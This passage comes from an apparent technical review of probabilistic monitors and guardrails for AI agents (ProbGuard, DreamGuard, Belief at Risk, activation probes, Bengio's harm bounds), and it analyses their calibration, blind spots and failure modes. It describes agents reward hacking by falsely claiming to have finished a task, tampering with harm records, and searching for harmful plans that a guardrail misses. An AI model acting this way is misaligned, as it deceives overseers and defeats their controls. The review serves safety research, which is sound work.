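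The type of task mattered more than the previous state. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all the tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46.3% from a "mild" risk state and 29.5% from a "critical" one. "Mild" states looked more dangerous because they occurred disproportionately in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Using a separate chain for each type of task removed the anomaly. The five-step risk from a "mild" state was 85% in communication tasks, while in system administration and debugging the risk was below 5% from any state.

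This difference also makes the monitor's results less impressive. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run from the start would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor did no better on its test runs, so the results offer little support for the chain itself. The labels contribute to the problem, because an irreversible email sent after the agent has read sensitive data counts as a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive details first.

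Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain also has no state for a finished task, so every run reaches a violation if it goes on long enough. The small chain would behave the same way without its 18% chance of finishing, since r would become 1. They therefore forecast only the next few steps, which gives more useful numbers, but the operator must choose how far ahead to look.

ProbGuard's transition probabilities stay fixed during deployment, so its forecast changes only when the agent enters a new state. After a model update or a change of tasks, the monitor would still use probabilities estimated from the agent's earlier behavior. Updating them would be easy in principle, since each new transition adds 1 to a count. But the new data would not show how the runs that the monitor stopped would have ended, and those are the runs that looked dangerous. ProbGuard also needs to read the conditions directly,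 whereas a filter such as Belief at Risk tracks a state that it cannot observe.

### States learned by a neural network

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses no hand-written states. A fixed language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A recurrent neural network uses these to update a summary of the run at each step. The network predicts what the summary would be after the proposed action and derives two scores from that prediction, one for whether the action itself is hazardous and one for whether a hazard is approaching.

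Neither score is the kind of posterior probability the audit rule needs. In training, the target for the second score is 1 on the step just before a hazard, about 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. These targets measure how close a known hazard is, not how often hazards follow such steps. DreamGuard then combines the hazard score with two running averages of the second score, using a formula that treats the three as separate sources of evidence. Both averages come from the same numbers, so the combined score can count the same evidence twice.

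Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe runs, recording the highest combined score at any step of each run. With 99 safe runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th lowest of these maximums. A new safe run would then have at most about a 5% chance of crossing it at any point, provided that it resembled the earlier ones. Because the threshold is based on each run's maximum, the false-alarm rate applies to a whole run instead of a single step. DreamGuard holds an action for a closer look when the combined score exceeds this threshold, and blocks it outright when the hazard score is very high.

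Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated the system on SafetyDrift's runs, then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks that consist mostly of attacks on agents:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (held-out runs) | 96.3% | 3.7% | 26 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 7.9 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 5.5 |
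| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 2.6 |

The first row is the least informative because task type predicts so much on SafetyDrift. The reported percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 27 safe runs, in which case the 3.7% false-alarm rate would be a single false alarm. The false-alarm rate in the other rows is up to eight times as high as in the first. This increase is the effect of drift on a calibrated threshold, and Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating on data from the setting where the system will run.

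Early warning also transferred poorly. DreamGuard intervened before the hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs but in only 34.8% of unsafe ASSE-Security runs, where many hazards arrive in a single step. Even on SafetyDrift, a high score can come from recognising a hazardous action instead of forecasting it. In one published example, an agent updating a software package scored 0.007 on the step before the hazard and 0.921 when it proposed the step the benchmark labels hazardous, a request to the public index of Python packages.

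The summary of earlier steps seems to help. When Lin and colleagues removed it, DreamGuard flagged every unsafe run in ASSE-Security but also 73.7% of the safe ones.

In a live test on 100 ASSE-Security cases, with GPT-5.1 as the agent and simulated tools, DreamGuard achieved a safe result in 35 of 48 dangerous cases, compared with 9 without any guard. The agent completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without a guard. With the best competing guard, it also completed 47 harmless tasks, and 32 dangerous cases ended safely. Lin and colleagues set the tolerated false-alarm rate at 60% for this test, but DreamGuard reduced the number of completed harmless tasks by only two, so the nominal rate was a poor guide to the disruption an operator would have seen.

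Lin and colleagues did not compare DreamGuard with ProbGuard, so there is no direct test of learned states against expert ones. Learned states save the work of writing conditions but require people to label the step at which each training run became hazardous. On ASSE-Security, two reviewers chose exactly the same step in 79.6% of cases. A ProbGuard alarm identifies a rule and a state that an auditor can check against the trace, while a DreamGuard alarm is a pair of scores from a network whose internal summary has no stated meaning.

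## Belief at Risk, a filter that uses a language model as its sensor

*Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) describes a way to estimate hidden states, such as whether an agent has strayed outside the scope of its task, when the evidence lies in emails, logs and tool outputs. A language model reads the evidence and gives a probability for each state, and a Bayesian filter combines these readings with expectations about how the states change over time.

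Dixon wrote the proposal with financial firms in mind, and the hidden states in its only experiment are stock-market conditions. The mathematics works for any set of states, so the invented examples below apply it to an agent that may be acting outside its scope.

### How the filter weighs a reading

The operator chooses the states in advance, along with a table of transition probabilities like ProbGuard's. At each step, the filter uses the table to carry the previous probabilities forward, which gives a predicted probability for each state before any new evidence. The language model then reads the new evidence and returns its own probability q(s) for each state s. The filter computes

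posterior(s) = q(s)^η × predicted(s) / Σⱼ [q(j)^η × predicted(j)]

The sum runs over all the states and makes the posteriors add up to 1. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1. The filter ignores the language model's reading when η is 0 and gives it full weight when η is 1. Values in between weaken the reading, which statisticians call tempering.

Suppose there was a 2% chance that the agent was out of scope at the previous step. An out-of-scope agent has a 95% chance of staying out of scope, and an in-scope agent has a 0.1% chance of going out of scope. The predicted probability is 0.95 × 2% + 0.001 × 98%, which is still about 2%. The language model reads the latest logs and returns 70%. At full weight, the posterior odds are 2/98 × 70/30 = 0.048, or a probability of 4.5%. With an exponent of 0.5, the filter uses the square root of 70/30, and the probability is 3.0%.

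Dixon proves that the formula selects the one set of probabilities b that minimises

KL(b ‖ predicted) − η Σ b(s) log q(s)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The first term penalises departures from the prediction, and the second penalises disagreement with the language model. The result holds for any q, however unreliable, so it does not establish that the language model's numbers deserve any weight.

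The design is only partly Bayesian, as Dixon acknowledges, because the transition table and the exponent are fixed. A fully Bayesian version would put a Dirichlet prior on each row of the table and a Beta prior on the exponent, then average over both. The language model has no control over the agent's actions. It also returns a short rationale, which the filter does not use but an auditor can read later.

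### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the language model returns 70% at five steps in a row. At full weight and ignoring transitions, the odds rise by a factor of (70/30)⁵, or about 69, and the posterior reaches 58.5%. (Including the transitions above lowers it to about 53%, since an agent that has left its scope may return.) This calculation is correct if each reading draws on separate evidence. If all five rest on the same unusual log entry, the last four add nothing, and the posterior should stay at 4.5%, where it was after the first reading.

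An exponent of 0.2 restores that answer, because five readings at a fifth of the weight count as one full reading. But if the five readings were independent, the same exponent would leave the posterior at 4.5% when it should be 58.5%, so no fixed exponent suits both cases. Dixon presents the exponent as a guard against an overconfident language model and gives no method for choosing its value.

This overlap is certain if the monitor shows the language model the whole trace at every step. In the example, a single log entry that kept producing a reading of 70% would eventually push the posterior to about 96%. Showing the model only the new part of the trace would reduce the overlap, but the model could then miss harm that emerges over several steps.

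The filter can also count the base rate twice. Bayes' rule uses a likelihood, the probability of the evidence given each state, but the language model outputs the probability of each state given the evidence. The filter treats 70/30 as a likelihood ratio, which is correct only if the model started from even odds. If the model has already accounted for the 2% base rate, its 70% is the posterior, and the likelihood ratio of the evidence is (70/30)/(2/98), or about 114. The filter then applies the 2% prior a second time and outputs 4.5% instead of 70%.

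An operator who knew the model's own prior could divide it out, but that prior is hard to determine. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that language models judging biased coins often started from skewed priors, and that these priors caused most of their departures from Bayes' rule. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, report different errors in poker, where Llama-3.1-70B severely neglected base rates and gave too little weight to what its opponent's moves revealed.

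A designer could instead ask the model for the likelihoods directly. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, obtained priors, likelihoods and posteriors from language models in separate conversations, so each can be checked against the others. Consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* found that rough heuristic updates often led to better results on the final task than exact Bayesian ones, which suggests that the models' underlying probabilities were wrong.

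The contents of the prompt also matter. In a companion paper, *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026), the prompt includes the previous probabilities, and the language model does the whole update. Feeding that output into the Belief at Risk filter would count all the earlier evidence twice.

### A score that falls as danger becomes certain

Dixon condenses the filter's output into a single number, the Belief-at-Risk score:

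score = H × (1 + D) × CVaR

H is the normalised entropy of the posterior, −Σ b(s) log b(s) / log K for K states. It is 0 when one state has all the probability and 1 when every state is equally probable. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new posterior from the previous one, so it is zero when the posterior hasn't changed. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In the experiment it covers the previous 60 trading days, so it is roughly the average loss on the three worst days.

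With two states and the other terms equal, H is 1 when the posterior is 50% and 0.081 when the posterior for "out of scope" is 99%. The score is therefore about 12 times lower when the agent is almost certainly out of scope than when the two states are equally likely, and it is the same at 99% as at 1%. The change term offsets this only partly and briefly. A jump from 2% to 99% in one step raises 1 + D to 4.8, which brings the score to 39% of its value at 50%, and D returns to zero once the posterior settles. The tail loss doesn't correct the problem either, because it reflects past losses, and an agent about to cause its first loss has no past losses to count.

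In the same paper, Dixon distinguishes uncertainty, a property of the probabilities, from risk, a property of the losses that follow from acting on them. A confident agent with a wrong model can therefore be high-risk, but this score rates it as almost free of risk because entropy is one of the score's factors.

Two weeks later, *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) replaced the tail loss with the expected loss under the current posterior, Σ b(s)L(s), and dropped the exponent from the filter. The new score does depend on which state is probable. But if only the dangerous state causes a loss, the score peaks when that state's probability is about 70% and falls to zero when it is certain, because the score is still multiplied by entropy. The expected loss alone would be more useful to an auditor, since with two states it is pL, the quantity in the audit rule.

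### When to escalate, and what risk remains

*Belief at Risk* mentions escalation thresholds and "value-of-information escalation" but contains no formula for either. The companion paper by Dixon does define the value of information:

value of information = V(with the information) − V(without it)

V is the best expected result the operator can achieve. For an operator who always decides optimally, information never lowers V, so it is worth getting when it raises V by more than the operator gives up to get it.

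Applied to audits, this extends the earlier rule to an operator who can also block an action without auditing it. Suppose a harmful action loses $20,000 and blocking a harmless one costs $500. If the action is harmful with probability p, the expected cost is p × $20,000 for allowing it and (1 − p) × $500 for blocking it. Without an audit, the operator chooses the option with the lower expected cost. An audit that always finds the truth in time removes that cost, so the audit's value equals the lower expected cost.

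| Probability of harm | Entropy | Expected loss | Entropy × expected loss | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | $200 | $16 | $200 |
| 4.5% | 0.26 | $900 | $238 | $478 |
| 50% | 1.00 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $250 |
| 70% | 0.88 | $14,000 | $12,300 | $150 |
| 99% | 0.08 | $19,800 | $1,600 | $5 |

A $50 audit is worthwhile when the probability of harm is between 0.25% and 90%. Above 90%, the operator should block the action without an audit. This partly supports using entropy, since an audit has little value when its result is almost certain. But entropy peaks at 50%, while the value of the audit peaks at about 2.4%, because a harmful action costs 40 times as much as a mistaken block. If an operator had time for only one audit, either version of the score would lead them to audit a 50% case over a 4.5% case, even though auditing the 4.5% case is worth almost twice as much.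 The operator would also need a separate rule to block the action at 99%.

Dixon's follow-up comes closer to an escalation rule. It sets the share α, between 0 and 1, given to the AI's recommendation, with the rest going to that of an established reference process. The best α maximises expected return minus several penalties, including one for the cost of review and one equal to λ × α × score, where λ represents the organisation's caution. Dixon proves that, under certain conditions, a higher score never increases the AI's share. However, the score's weakness carries over, because this penalty falls to zero as danger becomes certain, and only the other terms can then keep the AI's share down. Blending also suits portfolios better than agents' actions, since an action such as deleting a file can't be carried out in part.

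*Belief at Risk* also has a formula for the risk that remains after controls such as human approval:

residual risk = (1 − κ) × score, with κ = 1 − incidents after / incidents before

In Dixon's example, an approval process cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, so κ is 0.8 and a fifth of the risk remains. κ is similar to the audit rule's d, the share of the loss that an audit averts, but it measures the reduction in the number of incidents, regardless of their size. If the 80 prevented incidents were trivial and the other 20 were not, most of the loss would remain. The comparison also assumes that nothing else changed. If the agent had taken twice as many actions in the second year, the rate of unauthorised actions per action taken would have fallen by 90%, not 80%.

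For an organisation with several kinds of risk, Dixon adds up the residual risks, weighting each by its share of past losses. A company that has never had a data leak would give privacy a weight of zero, so its residual privacy risk would be zero however careless its agents were. Past losses are a poor basis for the weights when the main worry is rare, severe events.

### The stock-market experiment

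Dixon tested the filter on daily prices for five large companies' shares and an S&P 500 index fund from January 2021 to December 2025. The experiment had no tool-using agents and no actions labelled as harmful. The language model assigned probabilities to four market regimes: risk-on, neutral, risk-off and crisis. Each regime had a fixed position in the index fund, from fully invested in risk-on to a full bet against the market in crisis, and the portfolio held the average of these positions, weighted by the posterior.

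"Neutral" was the most probable regime on 84% of days and "crisis" on about 8%, while "risk-on" was never the most probable. The highest posterior for "crisis" was 54%. Entropy averaged 0.36 and reached 0.84. The Belief-at-Risk score averaged 0.006 and peaked at 0.034. It was highest between March and June 2025, during uncertainty over US tariffs and then fighting between Israel and Iran. The portfolio returned 4.4% a year with a volatility of 10.7%, and its largest fall from a peak was 9.0%.

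Dixon reads the timing of the high scores as a sign that the score measures model risk. The 60-day window could explain part of the timing more simply, because a bad day in early April would keep the tail loss high until early July regardless of the language model's output. The experiment does not compare the score with a plain measure such as recent volatility, or test whether high scores preceded bad decisions. Dixon also omits the exponent, the transition table, the name of the language model and the calibration result that the method calls for, so readers cannot tell from the published figures whether tempering helped.

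The companion paper tests calibration on 18 monthly decisions in which an OpenAI model gave probabilities for five economic states. Dixon derived the "true" states from later market returns, so they are rough substitutes for the actual states.

| State | Average probability given | Actual frequency | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 7.4% | 27.8% | 0.255 | 0.201 |
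| Soft landing | 7.5% | 22.2% | 0.202 | 0.173 |
| Inflation shock | 16.5% | 16.7% | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Recession | 13.6% | 0% | 0.022 | 0 |
| Crisis | 55.0% | 33.3% | 0.336 | 0.222 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The last column gives the score of a forecaster who repeated each state's actual frequency every month. That forecaster has the benefit of hindsight, but beats the language model on all five states, including inflation shock, which Dixon describes as almost perfectly calibrated because the averages match. Eighteen months is a small sample, but it gives no reason to trust the readings at full weight. Dixon suspects that the crisis state absorbed several different kinds of worry, and a vague state such as "out of scope" could do the same. An update to the language model could also change its readings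 of identical evidence.

The follow-up tested shared authority on simulated markets and historical data, again without tool-using agents. In 500 simulations of an AI adviser that fails partway through, the largest fall averaged 34.8% when the AI had full control, 12.5% with shared authority and 11.8% with the reference process alone. Dixon also reports that when the AI was reliable, sharing authority cut the return per unit of volatility in the historical data from 1.56 to 0.39. Most of the protection seems to come from having a sound reference process to fall back on, which an agent handling someone's email usually lacks.

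### Reading the agent's internal state

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, use a different sensor, the agent's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. They study reward hacking, in which a model scores well on some measure without doing the intended task. They train a classifier on the activations of harmless and reward-hacking versions of a model, then use it to score each token of the agent's reasoning. The monitor combines these scores with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and with context such as the step number, the previous action and whether a shortcut is available. It uses them to predict whether the next action will be risky, early enough to stop it.

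The prediction comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

log-odds of a risky action = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so each term works like a likelihood ratio. But the regression fits all the weights together on labelled steps, so two signals that carry the same evidence share the weight, and the evidence isn't counted twice. An operator with enough labelled cases could set the exponent η in the Belief at Risk filter the same way, by keeping the predicted log-odds fixed and regressing outcomes on the log-odds of the language model's reading. The fitted weight would be η, and the constant would correct for a base rate the model had already used.

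Wilhelm and Kao tested the monitor in a simulated text-based household with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. Their main results cover 7,322 steps by five fine-tuned versions of the model Qwen. Of the next actions, 53% were bad in a broad sense that includes invalid moves, and 184 (2.5%) exploited a shortcut. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen risky step scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

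| Predicted action | Signals used | AUROC | Risky steps caught by flagging 20% of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad action | Activations | 0.565 | 19.7% |
| Any bad action | Entropy | 0.601 | 25.7% |
| Any bad action | All internal signals and context | 0.667 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Activations | 0.769 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Activations and entropy | 0.744 | 61.4% |
| Exploit | All internal signals and context | 0.756 | 60.3% |

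Context helps most with bad actions in general, for which activations alone are barely better than chance. For exploits, activations alone do best on both of these measures. Adding entropy improves only average precision, Wilhelm and Kao's primary measure, from 0.134 to 0.156.

Flagging 20% of steps by activations alone catches about 125 of the 184 exploits and flags 19% of the other steps, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. A flag therefore raises the probability of an exploit from 2.5% to 8.5%. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same ratio would raise it only to 0.036%, well below the 0.31% that justifies the $50 audit.

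Even this figure may overstate how well the monitor works. One version of Qwen, trained half on reward hacking, produced about three quarters of the exploits but took 8% of the steps. Flagging every step by that version would have caught more exploits than the best monitor in the table, with fewer than half the flags. (The published exploit rate for this version is 45%, but that appears to count each exploit under two labels, since only half that rate fits the total of 184.) The monitor was trained on other episodes from every version, so it may partly have learned to recognise the version. It does seem to detect more than that, because activations alone reached an AUROC of 0.83 within that version, in its best single setting, which had 39 exploits.

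High activation scores did not necessarily mean frequent exploits. The version trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score, 0.97, yet about 1% of its actions were exploits. A second, much smaller test used a simulated online shop. For Qwen, it included 30 bad purchases in 180 steps, and the AUROC was 0.60. The approach also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that use a model through an API usually don't have.

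## Bengio and colleagues' upper bound on the probability of harm

ProbGuard and the Belief at Risk filter each rely on a single model of how an agent comes to cause harm. If that model is wrong, the estimated probability of harm is wrong too, and no one can tell from the estimate alone. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose keeping many models and judging each action by a pessimistic one that still fits the data reasonably well.

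Bengio and colleagues call the models theories. Each theory assigns a probability to every observation the agent could make and a probability of harm to every action it could take. Each theory also has a weight, its posterior probability, which Bayes' rule updates after every observation. The guardrail blocks an action if the pessimistic theory's probability of harm exceeds a limit C. An operator could instead send the action for an audit.

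The design needs a record of what the agent observed, what it did and what happened next, along with information about which outcomes were harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave the source of that information to future work.

### Three theories that disagree

Suppose an agent proposes to delete old files from a company's shared folder, and three theories fit what it has seen so far.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
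|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| Staff occasionally need one | 0.25 | 2% |
| The billing system reads them every night | 0.05 | 60% |

The weighted average of the three probabilities is

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0357

or about 3.6%. A guardrail that blocks actions above 5% would let this one through, even though the true probability is 60% if the billing theory is right.

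Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of the probability of harm amounts to a vote, and the expert who is right may be in the minority. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the highest estimate among the experts who are plausible enough. Including every expert would be safe, but the least plausible one would then decide every case.

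If the weights are right, the audit rule should still use the average, because doing so minimises expected cost. The average of 3.6% is well above the 0.31% threshold at which a $50 audit is justified for a deletion that could lose $20,000. But the average does not show how the harm would cluster. If the agent cleaned 1,000 similar folders and nobody learned from the results, the average would predict about 36 harmful deletions, while the three theories predict 1, 20 and 600. An operator who could not survive 600 harmful deletions needs to know that there is a 5% chance of about that many.

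### A bound for independent data

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the theories all make different predictions and can be listed one after another, as computer programs can. The true theory must be on the list, with a prior above zero.

Under these conditions, the weight of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate. For each action, the cautious theory is the one with the largest value of

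weight × probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the true probability of harm is never higher than the cautious theory's. Once the true theory has the largest weight, another theory can match its product of weight and harm probability only by giving a higher probability of harm. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product, so it must be at least as pessimistic as the true theory.

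In the example, the products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.03, so the billing theory is the cautious one and the estimate is 60%. The method can fail when there is too little data. Suppose there were only two theories, one with a weight of 0.95 and a 5% probability of harm, the other with a weight of 0.05 and a 60% probability. The products would be 0.0475 and 0.03, and the estimate would be 5% even if the second theory were true.

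The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, so similar theories take many observations to distinguish. In the first section's example, auditing flagged actions was worthwhile at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 but not below about 1 in 29,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, raising the odds of that theory against the 1-in-29,000 theory by a factor of 100 would take about 110,000 audited actions on average.

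Independence is also unrealistic for an agent, since each action affects what it sees and does next.

### A bound for data that depend on the past

The second result drops the independence assumption and allows several theories to make the same predictions. It applies from the first observation, but it can fail with a probability δ that the operator chooses.

To use it, the operator lists the theories from the heaviest to the lightest and keeps each one for which

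weight ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all heavier theories)

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is at or above the true probability of harm at every step and for every action.

The proof depends on how the true theory's weight, w, changes. Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the average probability over all the theories. By Bayes' rule, the new weight is w × p(z)/m(z), so its inverse is m(z)/(w × p(z)). Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the expected value of the inverse is

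Σ p(z) × m(z)/(w × p(z)) = Σ m(z)/w = 1/w

The inverse weight therefore doesn't rise on average, so by Ville's inequality, the probability that the true theory's weight ever falls to δ times its prior is at most δ. If the weight stays above that level and α is below it, the true theory stays on the list, and the highest probability of harm given by any theory on the list is at least the true one.

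In the folder example, the second theory has 0.25/0.95 = 26% of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it, and the billing theory has 5%. With α = 0.1, the operator drops the billing theory and the bound is 2%. If α is lowered to 0.04, the operator keeps it and the bound rises to 60%.

However, the chance of failure that the operator accepts limits how large α can be. If the three theories started with equal priors of 1/3 and the operator accepts a 10% chance of failure, α must be below 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033. Any such cut-off keeps the billing theory, so the guarantee supports a bound of 60%. The bound falls to 2% only if α is above 0.05, which would require the operator to accept a chance of failure of more than 3 × 0.05 = 15%.

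Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound, which takes the largest product of any theory's weight and its probability of harm, and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example, this bound is 0.03/0.033, or 90%. If the true theory's prior were 0.3 or less, the bound would be at least 100% and therefore useless.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. There are ten arms, each with a known list of ten binary digits. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both have a 1, and each reward is that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists corresponds to a theory, and the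 agent starts with equal priors for all of them.

If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so pulling an arm with that average causes an explosion half the time. To keep the risk below 10%, an arm's average must be at least 1.28 below the threshold. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail blocks every arm.

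The experiment compared the guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several values of the limit C. One guardrail used the true theory, which no real operator would know.

| Source of the harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average over theories | No deaths at low limits; frequent deaths at higher ones, generally with less reward than the true theory |
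| Bound for independent data | Few deaths and little reward |
| Second bound, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, because it blocks almost everything |
| Second bound, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Second bound, α near 1 | Frequent deaths; more reward, until early deaths reduce it |

Even perfect knowledge did not prevent deaths at C = 0.1 because the limit applies to each step. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would die in 93% of episodes. A limit of 1% would still allow a risk of death of up to 22% per episode.

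The bounds showed no clear advantage over the average. However, the test favours the average because the program draws the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. The average is then the exact probability of harm given what the agent has seen. The second bound should be most useful when the prior is badly chosen, because it holds whichever theory is true as long as α is small enough. The experiment does not include a badly chosen prior.

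With 1,024 equally likely theories, a guarantee with a 10% failure rate needs a cut-off α below about 0.0001. Above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. A larger α may still work in practice. In a separate test with an agent that chose arms at random, a large α gave a bound at or above the true probability much more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The overall result was good because of the less dangerous actions, so an operator should check the bound separately on the dangerous ones.

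### Why the bound can block almost everything

A richer set of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also tends to give each theory a smaller prior, which requires a smaller α. Suppose the theories are computer programs and the prior halves with each extra bit. A true theory only 100 bits long would have a prior of about 1 in 10³⁰, and limiting the failure rate to 10% would require α to be below about 1 in 10³¹. The operator would then have to keep theories that nobody would take seriously, and one of them might give a high probability of harm to almost any action.

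More data may not stop the guardrail from blocking harmless actions because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still treat those actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might reduce the problem, but they give no limit on how much useful work the guardrail would block.

Blocking can also prevent the agent from getting the evidence that would clear an action. In the folder example, a single harmless deletion would cut the billing theory's weight from 5% to 2.1%. With α just below 0.033, that would remove the theory from the list and lower the bound from 60% to 2%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would never allow that deletion. An audit could get evidence without it, since a person could ask the billing team whether it uses the folder. This is a good reason to audit an action when the bound is high and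 block it only if the audit doesn't settle the question.

The weights are also hard to compute. The bandit experiment had only 1,024 theories, few enough to update every weight exactly, but a hidden list of 50 binary digits would mean about 10¹⁵. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate posteriors directly. They warn that finding the theories above the cut-off is much harder than estimating the posterior alone, and the guardrail has to do it while the agent waits.

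Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimators can approach the exact posterior with more computing power and no more data. That would make the weights more accurate but would not show which theory is true. In the folder example, an exact calculation would still give weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

### If the true theory is missing

Both bounds require the true theory to be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using the example of a fair coin and two false theories, one that the coin favours heads and another that it favours tails by the same amount. If the theories put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%, ten more heads than tails gives the first theory a weight of 98%, and ten more tails than heads gives the second theory the same weight. As the tosses continue, the weights keep swinging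 between such extremes and never settle, so a high weight does not prove that a theory is true.

With independent data, the total weight concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can be close in its overall predictions and still be badly wrong about a rare harm. If every theory on the list omits the fact that a folder holds the only copy of a contract, they may all underestimate the harm from deleting the folder, in which case the highest of their estimates will be too low.

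*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft, argues that the bound's guarantee is circular. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text written with language models, but the argument can be judged on its merits. To know that the list contains an adequate theory, somebody would have to check that the system models everything relevant to harm, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The draft also objects that the proofs work only for theories that can be listed one after another.

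Bengio and colleagues state the first condition and suggest that partial theories, which cover only what matters for a given decision, might remove the need for a single theory of everything. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep the condition for a later design. They defend it by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, and argue that such theories can express every known scientific model.

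That defence largely resolves the objection about listing, because finite texts and programs can be listed, but it only partly resolves the charge of circularity. A true theory may be expressible but have a prior so small that the bound is useless, or the neural network may fail to represent it. The criticism is strongest for agents with open-ended tasks. For an agent that only issues refunds through one payment system, an operator could list the plausible ways it could cause harm and test the theories against past refunds, without first solving AI safety in general.

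### False records and loopholes

Even a good set of theories is weighted using records of harm, which may be false. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether they count harm that occurs or harm that the system records. As long as the records are accurate, no observation favours either theory. If an agent then deletes the log entry for a harmful action, the second theory predicts the false record better and gains weight, even though the operator wants the first.

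They propose preventing the first false record. With a small enough α, both theories probably remain on the list until a false record is made. If the first theory also treats tampering with records as harmful, the bound for a tampering action will be high and the guardrail can block the action. This protection depends on the system recognising tampering in advance, and it weakens after the first failure.

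An agent might also look for actions whose harm the estimator underestimates. If the estimator wrongly clears 1 in 1,000 harmful plans and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. The two bounds assume exact posteriors, so they do not cover this risk, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. Such a guardrail could be expensive to run on every action.

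### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025, is developing a related system called Scientist AI, which the 2026 paper describes. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network trained to estimate the posterior probability that a statement is true. The training data distinguish facts, such as measurements, from records that somebody made a claim. The Predictor is meant to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

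The guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The guardrail could make the same comparison for an agent's proposed action.

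This guardrail averages over theories instead of taking the maximum over the plausible ones. The Predictor's target is the ordinary posterior, so an ideal Predictor would return 3.6% in the folder example. Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins and withholding answers when the approximation error is large, but they leave measuring that error to future work.

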